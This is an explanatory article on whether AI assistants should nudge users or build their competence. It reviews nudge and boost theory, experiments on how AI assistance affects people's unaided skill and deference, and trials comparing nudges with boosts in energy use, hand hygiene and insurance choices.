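# Should AI assistants build users' competence or steer how much they defer?

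## What is the difference between teaching users and steering them?

Users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini often defer to them, which means accepting an answer, a draft or a recommendation without judging it themselves. Someone who knows that an assistant outperforms them at a task has good reason to defer. Deference becomes a problem when the answer is wrong, or when it is so habitual that the user could no longer tell. To prevent this, a designer can arrange the interaction so that users act better, or can try to make users more capable. Behavioural scientists call the first approach nudging and the second boosting. They have debated the choice between them in public policy for about a decade, and some AI researchers now use the same terms.

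### Nudges and boosts

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea of a nudge, which they defined as any feature of the choice architecture that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way", provided that it forbids no option, leaves economic incentives largely unchanged and is "easy and cheap to avoid". Choice architecture is how options are presented, including their order, their wording and what happens if the person does nothing. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because it removes an option. Defaults are the standard example. Employers who enrol staff in a pension plan automatically, and let them opt out, get more savers than employers who wait for staff to sign up, because many people do nothing in either case.

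Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast nudges with boosts, which they define as "interventions that target competences rather than immediate behavior". The competence may be narrow, like bookkeeping, or broad, like reading statistics, and the person decides whether to use it. They compare the two approaches using retirement saving. In Thaler's Save More Tomorrow programme, employees commit now to raising their contributions whenever their pay goes up. The scheme works because giving up future money hurts less than giving up present money, and because inertia then keeps people in. A savings boost would instead teach a rule of thumb for spreading investments, or a way to picture oneself in old age, living on the money. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff do not claim that the boost would raise savings more, and leave that question to experiment.

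Nudging and boosting rest on different views of the mind. Nudging grew out of the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who catalogued systematic errors in human judgment. If such errors resist training, it makes sense to change people's surroundings rather than try to change how they think. Advocates of boosting think people can learn better procedures, and that many of the classic errors arose because experimenters presented information in an awkward form and gave no feedback.

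The contrast is sharpest between a nudge such as a default and a boost such as a training session:

| | Nudge | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Behaviour in a particular choice | A competence usable in many choices |
| Transparency | Can work without the person noticing | Purpose must be visible to the person |
| Cooperation | Little or none; inertia may be enough | Attention, effort and willingness to learn |
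| Predicted effect after it ends | Behaviour returns to where it was | Improvement persists |
| Main weakness | Depends on a designer with good aims | Fails where people lack ability or motivation |

Boosts need the user's cooperation. Their advocates argue that this makes them more respectful of the user, but it also makes them more likely to fail. Herzog and Hertwig (2025) warn in *Boosting* that the demands of taking part could leave less educated or more disadvantaged people behind. People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, so an assistant that requires effort may mostly help users who would have made the effort anyway.

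Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff turn the prediction about withdrawal into a practical test. If behaviour reverts when the intervention is removed and everything else is held fixed, the intervention was probably a nudge; if the change persists, it was more likely a boost. They allow for an exception. A nudge that people meet every day can leave a habit behind, and they write that such a nudge has turned into a boost. This is risky, because if persistence determines what counts as a boost, then "boosts last longer than nudges" is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. It is safer to classify an intervention by its target and treat persistence as a prediction. A lesson that people forget would then contradict the prediction.

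### One question, four responses

Herzog and Hertwig work through a medical problem that shows what the terms mean in practice. In an outpatient clinic, 10% of walk-in patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. High fever, chills and skin lesions occur together in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. If a man comes in with these symptoms, the probability that he has sepsis is 47%, but anyone who forgets how few patients have the disease will guess something near 80%. Suppose a junior doctor asks an assistant how likely it is that this man has sepsis.

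The assistant could give a plain answer, "47%", with no explanation. The doctor would then have the correct number but no way to check it, so they would have to rely on the assistant being right.

The assistant could also nudge the doctor by ticking an order for sepsis tests by default, which the doctor could remove with one click. The doctor may well do the right thing without forming any view of the probability, and the ticked box would influence them just as much if the assistant had misread the records.

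The assistant could instead withhold its figure until the doctor has typed in an estimate. This is friction, a deliberate delay, step or question between the user and the answer. Researchers call this kind of friction cognitive forcing because it is meant to make the doctor reason before seeing any advice. A doctor who types 80% and then sees 47% has a discrepancy to explain, but nothing in the procedure shows how to explain it.

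Finally, the assistant could teach the doctor to draw a frequency tree:

1. Imagine 100 patients.
2. Split them by disease: 10 have sepsis and 90 do not.
3. Split the 10. Eight have the symptoms and two do not.
4. Split the 90. Nine have the symptoms and 81 do not.
5. Keep only the patients with symptoms, 8 + 9 = 17 people, and ask how many of them have sepsis.

The probability of sepsis given the symptoms is therefore 8/(8 + 9), or about 47%. Bayes' rule, the general formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result: (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08/0.17. The tree is easier to follow because its whole numbers show the size of each group. The symptoms are far rarer among healthy patients, but there are so many more healthy patients that false alarms outnumber true cases, nine to eight.

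Teaching the tree is a boost as long as the doctor ends up able to draw one alone. A good tutor would probably use a scaffold, which is temporary support that structures the learner's thinking. The doctor might get a complete tree for the first problem, one with empty boxes for the second, and a blank page for the third. Whether the lesson worked depends on durability, meaning whether the doctor can still draw a tree in three months, and on transfer, the use of a skill on tasks that the learner never practised. Another diagnosis with different numbers would require near transfer, while noticing that a newspaper story about crime has left out the base rate would require far transfer.

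Not everyone would sort these responses the same way, because definitions of a nudge differ. Sunstein (2016), in *Do People Like Nudges?*, counts reminders, warnings, disclosures, GPS directions and recommendations as nudges, so the bare "47%" could be one too. Congiu and Moscati (2022), in *A Review of Nudges*, use a narrower definition, in which a nudge steers decisions by acting on cognitive biases. A correct probability would not count under that definition, because it exploits no bias. The narrower definition is more useful for AI assistants, since the wider one covers nearly everything an assistant produces.

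### Where the categories overlap

Friction is a technique that designers use for different ends, rather than a third category alongside nudges and boosts. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) collected 73 friction designs from 24 papers and sorted most of them by mechanism, such as making the user contribute something, restricting access, or changing the form of the output. Designs with the same mechanism can serve different purposes. Social media designers often add a delay to steer people to scroll less, while Chen and Gero wanted people to keep using the chatbot but do more of the thinking. One of their designs makes users draft a tentative reply before the model responds, which prompts reasoning fairly directly. Another blurs the answer unless the user holds down four keys at once, which makes copying impractical but may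 not make the user think any harder.

Some friction is too strong to count as a nudge. For *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) built an essay-writing assistant that coached users from the start but would not generate text directly until the draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. Users could not click past this requirement, so it fails Thaler and Sunstein's condition that a nudge be easy to avoid. For a comparison group, the assistant unlocked text generation after the same length of time as for a matched user, whatever the writer had done in the meantime. This let the researchers separate the effect of having to engage from the effect of having to wait.

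People also impose friction on themselves. Herzog and Hertwig describe one sec, an app that interrupts users for a few seconds whenever they try to open an app they have chosen to open less. After six weeks, users opened those apps 57% less. This is self-nudging, which means arranging one's own surroundings or settings to steer one's later behaviour. Herzog and Hertwig class it as a boost because the person has learned to do the arranging and can undo it at will. A doctor who sets an assistant always to ask for an estimate first would be self-nudging, but not if the hospital chose the setting, even though the screen would look the same.

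Some nudges also resemble boosts. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, divide nudges into architectural ones, such as defaults and shelf positions, and educative ones, such as warnings, reminders and the hotel sign reporting how many guests reuse their towels. *Misconceptions about nudges* cites calorie labels as nudges that strengthen people's capacity to choose for themselves. Sunstein had already answered the proponents of boosting that "some of the best nudges are boosts". Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish long-term boosts, which add a lasting skill, from short-term boosts, which improve performance on the problem at hand, and they concede that short-term boosts and educative nudges largely overlap. If the assistant had written "of 17 patients with these symptoms, 8 have sepsis", that could be called either a short-term boost or an educative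 nudge, because the doctor would have understood this case better than from a percentage but would still need help with the next one.

Apart from a moral dispute about autonomy, the remaining disagreement is mostly about how ambitious to be. A clear label helps only where somebody has put one, but a doctor who can convert percentages into frequencies can also cope with a badly written leaflet or an assistant that presents numbers badly.

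Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction to the explanations that AI systems give for their outputs. On this account, explanations of a single output and explanations phrased in familiar concepts are closer to nudges. Explanations of how the whole system behaves are closer to boosts, as are counterfactual explanations, which tell the user what would have had to differ for the output to change. The proposal is theoretical, but it points to a competence that the sepsis example leaves out. Besides skill at the task, users can acquire AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail well enough to use and judge them.

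### What the studies measure

The simplest outcome is assisted performance, which is how well people do with the assistant. Unassisted performance is how well they do after it is taken away. Su and colleagues measured something of each kind by having participants write an essay and then, with no AI, judge eight short passages, half of which contained errors. The two outcomes can easily diverge. The doctor with the pre-ticked order might treat every patient correctly and be no better at estimating risk when the system goes down. The doctor who is learning to draw trees will be slower at first, and perhaps less accurate than the assistant, but will gain a skill that only an unassisted test would reveal.

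Other measures concern how people treat the advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice. Underreliance is rejecting right advice when one's own answer is worse. Reducing one can increase the other. In a hypothetical case, an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One user accepts every answer. Another, whom friction has made more sceptical, rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and finds the right ones, but also replaces 15 of the 80 right answers with mistakes.

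| | Accepts everything | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 80 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Overreliance | 20 of 20 wrong answers | 10 of 20 |
| Underreliance | 0 of 80 right answers | 15 of 80 |

The friction would look like a success in a study that reported only overreliance, which it halved, but a failure in one that reported only accuracy. Neither measure would show how many questions each user could have answered alone.

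Such partial reporting is common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported accuracy and 13 reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. The review also notes that older measures count it as overreliance when a user already believed the wrong answer and the assistant then agreed, even though the advice didn't sway the user. A newer pair of measures leaves such cases out. One measures how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and the other measures how often people who started out right keep their answer despite incorrect advice.

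To calculate these, researchers need the user's own initial answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected it before showing the advice. Asking for an answer first is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Many experiments therefore impose it on everyone, including the participants meant to represent ordinary use, and may well understate how much people defer when nobody asks for their opinion first.

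Because studies score performance on different scales, researchers often report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by that spread:

effect size = (average with the intervention − average without it) / standard deviation

If the comparison group averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the group that received training averages 63, the effect size is 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee then does better than about 62% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if training had no effect. Psychologists conventionally treat effects of roughly 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The same three-point difference would give an effect of 0.6 if scores were spread half as widely, so a larger effect can reflect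 more uniform participants as well as a better intervention. When the outcome is overreliance, a negative effect is an improvement.

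## What does ordinary AI assistance do to people's own judgment?

Nudges, friction and lessons all take users' time or effort, so there is little reason to add them to an assistant unless plain answers do some harm. Researchers have looked for harm by taking the assistant away and testing what people can do alone, and by testing whether people accept an assistant's wrong answers. They have found effects with both methods, but most of the experiments lasted about an hour or less, and the few studies of longer use have conflicting results.

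### Taking the assistant away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. The first 12 progressed from sums like 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step calculations, and about half the participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar while they solved them. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and anyone could click a button to skip a problem.

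People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, while the control group, who had worked alone throughout, solved 74% (73% on Liu and colleagues' project page). The AI group skipped 20% of problems and the control group 11%. Skips counted as failures, so part of the gap reflects people not trying. But the AI group also did worse on the problems they attempted, where the success rates work out to about 71% for the AI group and 83% for the control group.

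The researchers point out a flaw in this experiment. To remove people who could not do fractions at all, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but a weak participant with an assistant could pass by copying its answers. They excluded 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the control group. The experiment therefore compared nearly everyone who had the assistant with roughly the stronger three-quarters of those who did not.

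The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by basing exclusions on a short pretest that everyone took unaided. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the assistant did. After 11 practice problems, unassisted performance was 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough that it could have been chance. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions like those in American college entrance tests, five with the assistant and three without. Any answer given in under five seconds was counted as a skip, since that was too little time to read the texts.

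| Experiment | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group | Effect size (solving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, better controlled | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The six-point gap is the better estimate for arithmetic, and it is a small effect by the usual convention. It probably reflects missed practice more than lost ability. The control group had just done 11 problems by themselves and had seen the correct solution after each mistake. One of the three final problems was an exact repeat of one they had practised. Practising with an unrestricted chatbot also lowered students' later unaided maths performance in a Turkish school trial.

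Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence. They suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, and that people who never struggle don't learn what they are capable of. Neither explanation has direct support yet. Annoyance would also lead people to skip, particularly when their pay does not depend on their answers, and losing GPT-5 halfway through is more annoying than losing a page of examples.

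### Answers and hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This does not show that hints are harmless, which would be useful for designers of assistants to know.

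People chose how to use the assistant, so differences in ability or motivation could explain some or all of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers. The 12% who said they had not used the assistant at all solved 89% of the problems, 12 points more than the control group, though both groups had practised alone. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to make anyone better at fractions, so these people were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the three-question pretest was too coarse to detect this.

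*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) gives slightly better evidence about cause because it varied the cost of asking for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. But participants still chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may simply have asked more. People's scores with the assistant also overestimated how well they would do without it, which matters for teachers and employers, who increasingly see only assisted work.

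### When the assistant is wrong

To learn how people treat an assistant's answers, researchers have to test them while they have the assistant, not just without it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examined whether people admit that they do not know an answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. They picked details that online text rarely mentions, because language models tend to invent answers to such questions. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

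The table gives the share of questions on which people declined to answer. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: prepared AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
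| 2: confidence ratings added | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: payment rule shown with every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown without a request | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the groups with no money at stake in the last three experiments, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly despite attempting more. Some of the people with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. People with AI were also more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without the assistant and 76 with it.

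Putting money at stake helped somewhat. In experiment 3, people with the assistant consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 otherwise, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. This suggests that people can set an assistant's advice aside when they have a reason to. But under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more likely right than wrong, and most people with the assistant still answered. At the rates in experiment 2, the average participant stood to lose about 38 cents over six questions with the assistant and about 8 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues note that the stakes were small and that larger ones might help more.

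They also argue that, because the advice was wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation. This goes too far, because whether deference is justified depends on what the user could have known at the time, and participants had little reason to suspect that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail. If an assistant is usually right about films, its user has some reason to trust its answer to a question about a turtle. When the researchers tested the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

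The experiments show overreliance on a large scale and a failure to recognise a type of question on which language models are weak, but they don't show that people would be better off saying "I don't know" more often in everyday use. If an assistant were right 95% of the time, saying it less often would mostly be an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as steeply when the advice is usually correct.

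### Programmers and doctors

The effect of AI assistance on people's own abilities matters especially in skilled work, where someone has to catch the assistant's mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. All of them regularly used the programming language Python, but none had used Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

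The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin and supported Shen through its fellowship programme. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations overall and was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, and that difference could easily be chance.

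Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of people using the assistant. Seven people asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65% on the quiz, close to the group without AI, and took 22 minutes. Four people had the assistant write everything and averaged 39% in 19.5 minutes. The groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is open to the same doubt as the one involving hint-seekers in the fractions experiment.

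The recordings also let Shen and Tamkin check whether participants used AI when told not to. In an early pilot, 35% of those told not to use it did so anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings, so the main study used a platform that made checking possible. Liu and colleagues mostly relied on asking participants not to use other tools. Some may well have ignored the request, which could have widened or narrowed the gaps the study found.

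The writer Tom Smykowski, quoted in InfoQ (2026), objects that the Trio experiment shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. He is right, and Anthropic similarly suggests in its account that AI may speed up work people already know how to do but hinder them from learning new skills. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with tools that write code with little prompting, because composing a question at least makes people think about the problem.

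Evidence that AI wears away skills people already have comes mainly from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies one study with direct evidence of lost skill, published by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. They studied colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

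The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients, the season or a longer trend could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused it.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such fall. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, so the software helped them while it was on. After adjusting for which doctors did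 the procedures, their final rate was neither better nor worse than their first.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish fall may be temporary. Budzyń's team measured unassisted procedures while the same doctors were using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. This is possible, but the Norwegian trial is not strong evidence that using AI leaves skills intact. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The statistical uncertainty is consistent with a fall of about five percentage points among them, nearly as large as the Polish one. The beginners' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and the experience they gained in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

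### When people learn from the assistant

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that practising with AI can improve unaided work. They gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles, some practised without it, and some did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI. The letters by people who had practised with the tool were 0.38 standard deviations better than those by people who had practised alone, and the advantage was about the same a day later. The people who used the tool had also worked less, making about a quarter as many keystrokes during practice. Most people asked to predict the result had expected practising alone to teach more.

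In this case, people who used AI lost little by not practising alone, since a day later those who had practised alone did no better than those who had not practised at all. Seeing the principles at work in a finished letter seems to have helped. In a later experiment, people who only read an AI-revised letter, without further practice, improved as much as those who used the tool. Unlike the answer to a fraction problem, a finished cover letter shows the reader how to produce one.

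The main measure may overstate the tool's benefit, because raters scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied. The AI group had a smaller advantage when other raters compared pairs of letters and chose which candidate they would rather interview. Its letters were chosen 54% of the time, against 50% for those of people who had practised alone. In another experiment, the AI group's letters scored higher than those of people who had received comments from professional editors, but were no more likely to win a hypothetical interview.

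*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), an older experiment with beginning programmers, also found no harm. Learners who had used a code generator did as well without it as learners who had never used one, and slightly but not significantly better a week later. During training, they had also changed code by hand after generating it, so they still got practice. InfoQ quotes another study's conclusion that the use of language models it examined "might not hinder, and could potentially aid, student performance".

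Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents, whose productivity rose by about 15% with an AI assistant. According to ZNetwork's account of the study, agents who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement when it was temporarily unavailable. They had presumably learned better replies by reading its suggestions, much as the letter writers learned from examples.

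### From minutes to years

The short experiments are good evidence that people who get ready-made answers while learning a procedure learn less of it, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of use. Liu and colleagues, like Shen and Tamkin, tested people immediately after removing the assistant, and the cover-letter study waited only a day. Someone who misses ten minutes of practice on fractions can make it up in ten minutes. The loss would build up only if people kept delegating and never practised, and no experiment has followed the same users long enough to find out whether they do. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects would be profound and hard to reverse if their results held over longer periods.

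*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this question is hard to settle. Controlled experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but not at the scale of current AI use. Usage records from real assistants cover that scale, but they show how people use the skills they already have, not whether they are forming new ones.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses practice records from 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, between 2018 and 2025. A practice pattern that the paper links to AI use was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among users who also appeared on the rosters of two elite contests. Perhaps the stronger programmers used AI alongside practice, while the others used it instead of practicing. But the records can't rule out that people turned to AI because they were already improving slowly.

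A more optimistic view is that users will adapt by learning where assistants fail, asking for explanations when they want to learn, and letting go of skills they no longer need, as most people have with long division. Some of the evidence fits this view. Ten cents a question was enough to make people consult a bad assistant less often. People who practised cover letters with AI did not overrate their own writing afterwards. Anthropic leaves open whether the programmers' disadvantage would fade as they became more fluent.

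Liu and colleagues reply that people need some skills in order to learn others. A child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, whatever tools are available. This argument is strong for children but weaker for adults who learned fractions long ago.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise a different problem in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, one that also affects experts. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. Letting a skill go is reasonable if nobody will need it again, but not if people are supposed to use it to check the assistant's work.

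Adaptation also depends on users finding out when they were wrong to defer. Better assistants make fewer mistakes, so users have fewer chances to learn what the mistakes look like. Feedback also comes much faster in some kinds of work than in others. A programmer whose code crashes knows within minutes, while a doctor who misses an adenoma may not find out for years.

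## When teaching and nudging are tested against each other, which works better?

If plain answers can deprive people of practice and lead them to accept mistakes, designers have to choose between steering users and teaching them. Behavioural scientists have compared the two directly in experiments on electricity use, hand hygiene, insurance, gambles and meals, but not with AI assistants. Neither approach consistently works better, and there is little evidence so far that the effects of teaching last longer, which is the main practical argument for it.

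### Electricity in student dormitories

The longest comparison took place in Swedish student dormitories over 29 weeks, from November 2021 to June 2022. The researchers randomly divided students into three groups and tracked their use of electricity and warm water. All the students could look up their own consumption online and read energy-saving tips, but in different forms:

- The information group saw their consumption in a table and got a single list of links to tips.
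- The nudge group got the same links, but saw a chart comparing their consumption with the other participants' average. The website also asked them to pledge a 10% saving and showed their progress towards it.
- The boost group saw a plain table, but had stickers on their stove, fridge and bathroom door. Scanning a sticker with a phone opened that week's tip for the appliance.

Of the 98 students who signed up, 65 stayed in the analysis. The boosted students used 26.6% less electricity than the nudged students, a statistically significant difference. The published percentages fit together only if the researchers divided each gap by the average of the two groups. Measured against the nudged group's use, the difference is about 23%. But neither group differed significantly from the information group. The boosted students used 6.3% less than that group and the nudged students used 20.4% more,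 so most of the gap comes from high consumption among the nudged students rather than savings among the boosted ones. The nudge may have backfired, perhaps because students relaxed when they learned that they used less than average. The nudged group may also have contained heavier users to begin with.

Random assignment makes a large initial imbalance unlikely, but a third of the students dropped out or were excluded, some after the experiment began. The researchers had no record of what each student had used beforehand, so they could not check whether the remaining groups were alike. The gap was already significant in the first four weeks, when the boosted students had seen only a few rounds of tips.

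Consumption fell in both groups until about week 8. The nudged students' consumption then rose again within a month, while the boosted students' consumption stayed low and fell further in the last weeks. This fits the prediction that people stop noticing nudges but accumulate skills. However, both interventions ran until the end and nobody measured consumption afterwards, so the results don't show whether the effects last once the interventions stop.

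It is also unclear why the boost worked, if it did. In theory, the tips taught students how to save energy, and the students then applied what they had learned. The boosted students did open far more tips than the others, and they became more confident that they could save energy. But they did not score significantly higher on the final quiz about saving energy, so the trial doesn't show that they became more competent. It doesn't rule that out either, because only 31 students answered the final survey. The rise in confidence is based on just seven boosted students.

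Without a measurable gain in competence, it is about as plausible that the sticker simply reminds people about energy whenever they open the fridge. The sticker would then be a nudge, and the saving would presumably fade once people removed it.

For the first 12 weeks the interventions dealt only with electricity, and the researchers checked whether they also affected warm water use. They found no significant difference between the groups, either in that period or overall. This was a hard test for the boost, because knowing how to run a fridge efficiently doesn't teach people to take shorter showers.

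### Posters on hospital wards

In *Improving hand hygiene in hospitals*, Van Roekel, Reinhard and Grimmelikhuijsen (2021) did remove their interventions, but they followed up for only a week. They compared three wards of a Dutch hospital. In the nudge ward, posters and flyers with the slogan "in good hands" presented hand hygiene as a way of caring for patients. In the boost ward, posters gave infection risks as simple frequencies, such as one in every twenty patients catching an infection in hospital. The third ward had no posters. An observer recorded whether nurses cleaned their hands when the protocol required it.

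The table shows how often they did so. The percentages follow from the coefficients of the study's statistical model.

| Ward | First check | Second check | Posters up | Posters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 52% | 53% | 89% | 75% |
| Boost | 48% | 56% | 77% | 80% |
| No posters | 57% | 44% | 55% | 61% |

The nudge had the larger immediate effect, raising compliance by 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for the boost. After the posters came down, compliance rose slightly in the boost ward and fell by 14 points in the nudge ward, where it was still much higher than at the start.

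These figures fit the theory, but they rest on very few observations. In the last round the observer recorded 67 opportunities to clean hands across all three wards, so the difference between 75% and 80% amounts to one or two handwashes. The ward without posters is also an unreliable baseline. Its rate rose by 17 percentage points between the second check and the last, close to the 22 and 24 points in the other two wards, but by only four points from the first check to the last. When van Roekel and colleagues compared the wards directly, neither intervention had a statistically significant effect after the posters were removed. They found the lasting effect of the boost only when they analysed its ward separately.

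Each intervention ran on only one ward, so anything else that happened there that month would look like an effect of the posters. The observer could also see which posters were up. Nobody tested whether the nurses in the boost ward understood infection risks any better, and their poster taught only two facts. Van Roekel and colleagues acknowledge that their boost had features of a nudge and their nudge had some features of a boost.

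### Insurance and gambles

A boost can also move people in the opposite direction to the one intended. In *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, Bradt (2019) asked 320 Americans recruited online to imagine owning a $300,000 house on the coast. Each year, the house had a 1% chance of a flood that would cause $75,000 of damage. The expected loss was 0.01 × $75,000 = $750 a year, or $62.50 a month. Participants said how much they would pay per month for full cover.

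A control group saw only the 1% figure. The boost explained how to read a probability as a frequency, so that 1% means one in 100. One nudge added that the chance of at least one flood in 30 years was about 26%, which is 1 − 0.99³⁰. The other nudge, an emotional one, gave the 26% figure with photographs of floods and descriptions of recent hurricane damage.

The control group offered $58 a month on average, the boosted group $50 and the group with the emotional nudge $71. The group given only the 30-year figure did not clearly differ from the control group. Bradt concludes that nudges work better in this setting, and suggests that "one in 100" may have made the flood seem too unlikely to bother with.

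It is unclear whether the nudge led to better decisions. Bradt counted higher demand as success because too few Americans in flood zones are insured, but his participants already offered close to the expected loss without any help. Among those willing to buy insurance, the boosted group offered $1.53 less than the expected loss and the group shown photographs offered $10.01 more. But nearly a fifth of the boosted group did not want insurance, compared with under 2% of those shown the photographs. Someone who dislikes risk may sensibly pay more than the expected loss, so these figures don't show who chose well. Participants were also insuring an imaginary house and spent no real money.

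Nudges that promote insurance do not work everywhere. In *Default Options and Insurance Demand*, Robinson, Botzen and colleagues found that making flood cover the default raised the likelihood of insuring by 17 to 18 percentage points among Dutch homeowners with little or no experience of floods, but had no overall effect in the UK.

Franklin, Folke and Ruggeri (2019), in *Optimising nudges and boosts for financial decisions under uncertainty*, used a clearer standard for a good choice. Their participants chose between a certain amount and a gamble, for example between $200 for sure and a 25% chance of $910. The expected value of the gamble is 0.25 × $910 = $227.50, so the researchers counted the gamble as the better choice. A control group got no help. The other three groups got one of the following:

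- a social nudge, which said which option most people chose
- a disclosure nudge, which gave the expected value of each option
- a boost, which taught people to calculate expected values and advised them to pick the higher one. They could not go on until they had solved three practice problems.

Among 1,009 Americans, the boost led to the best choices when the options were gains, and disclosure led to the best choices when they were losses. Most of the benefit went to people who had chosen badly before the intervention. With gains, people who had already chosen well made worse choices after the boost than similar people in the control group, perhaps because the lesson led them to replace a sound instinct with a faulty calculation.

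Franklin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 414 people in Serbia. The interventions again made a difference for choices about gains, but for losses the researchers found no clear evidence that any of them had an effect. They also added two gambles for small amounts of real money. In the gamble involving a gain, 46% of the boosted group chose the better option, compared with 28% of the control group and about a quarter of each nudge group. This result is encouraging for the boost, but it comes from a single question.

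The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of gains and losses from the effect of having to take a risk, because the gamble was always the better option for gains and the certain amount was always better for losses. Expected value is also an imperfect standard. A person who needs $200 for rent has a good reason to refuse the gamble, and the boost taught people to ignore that reason.

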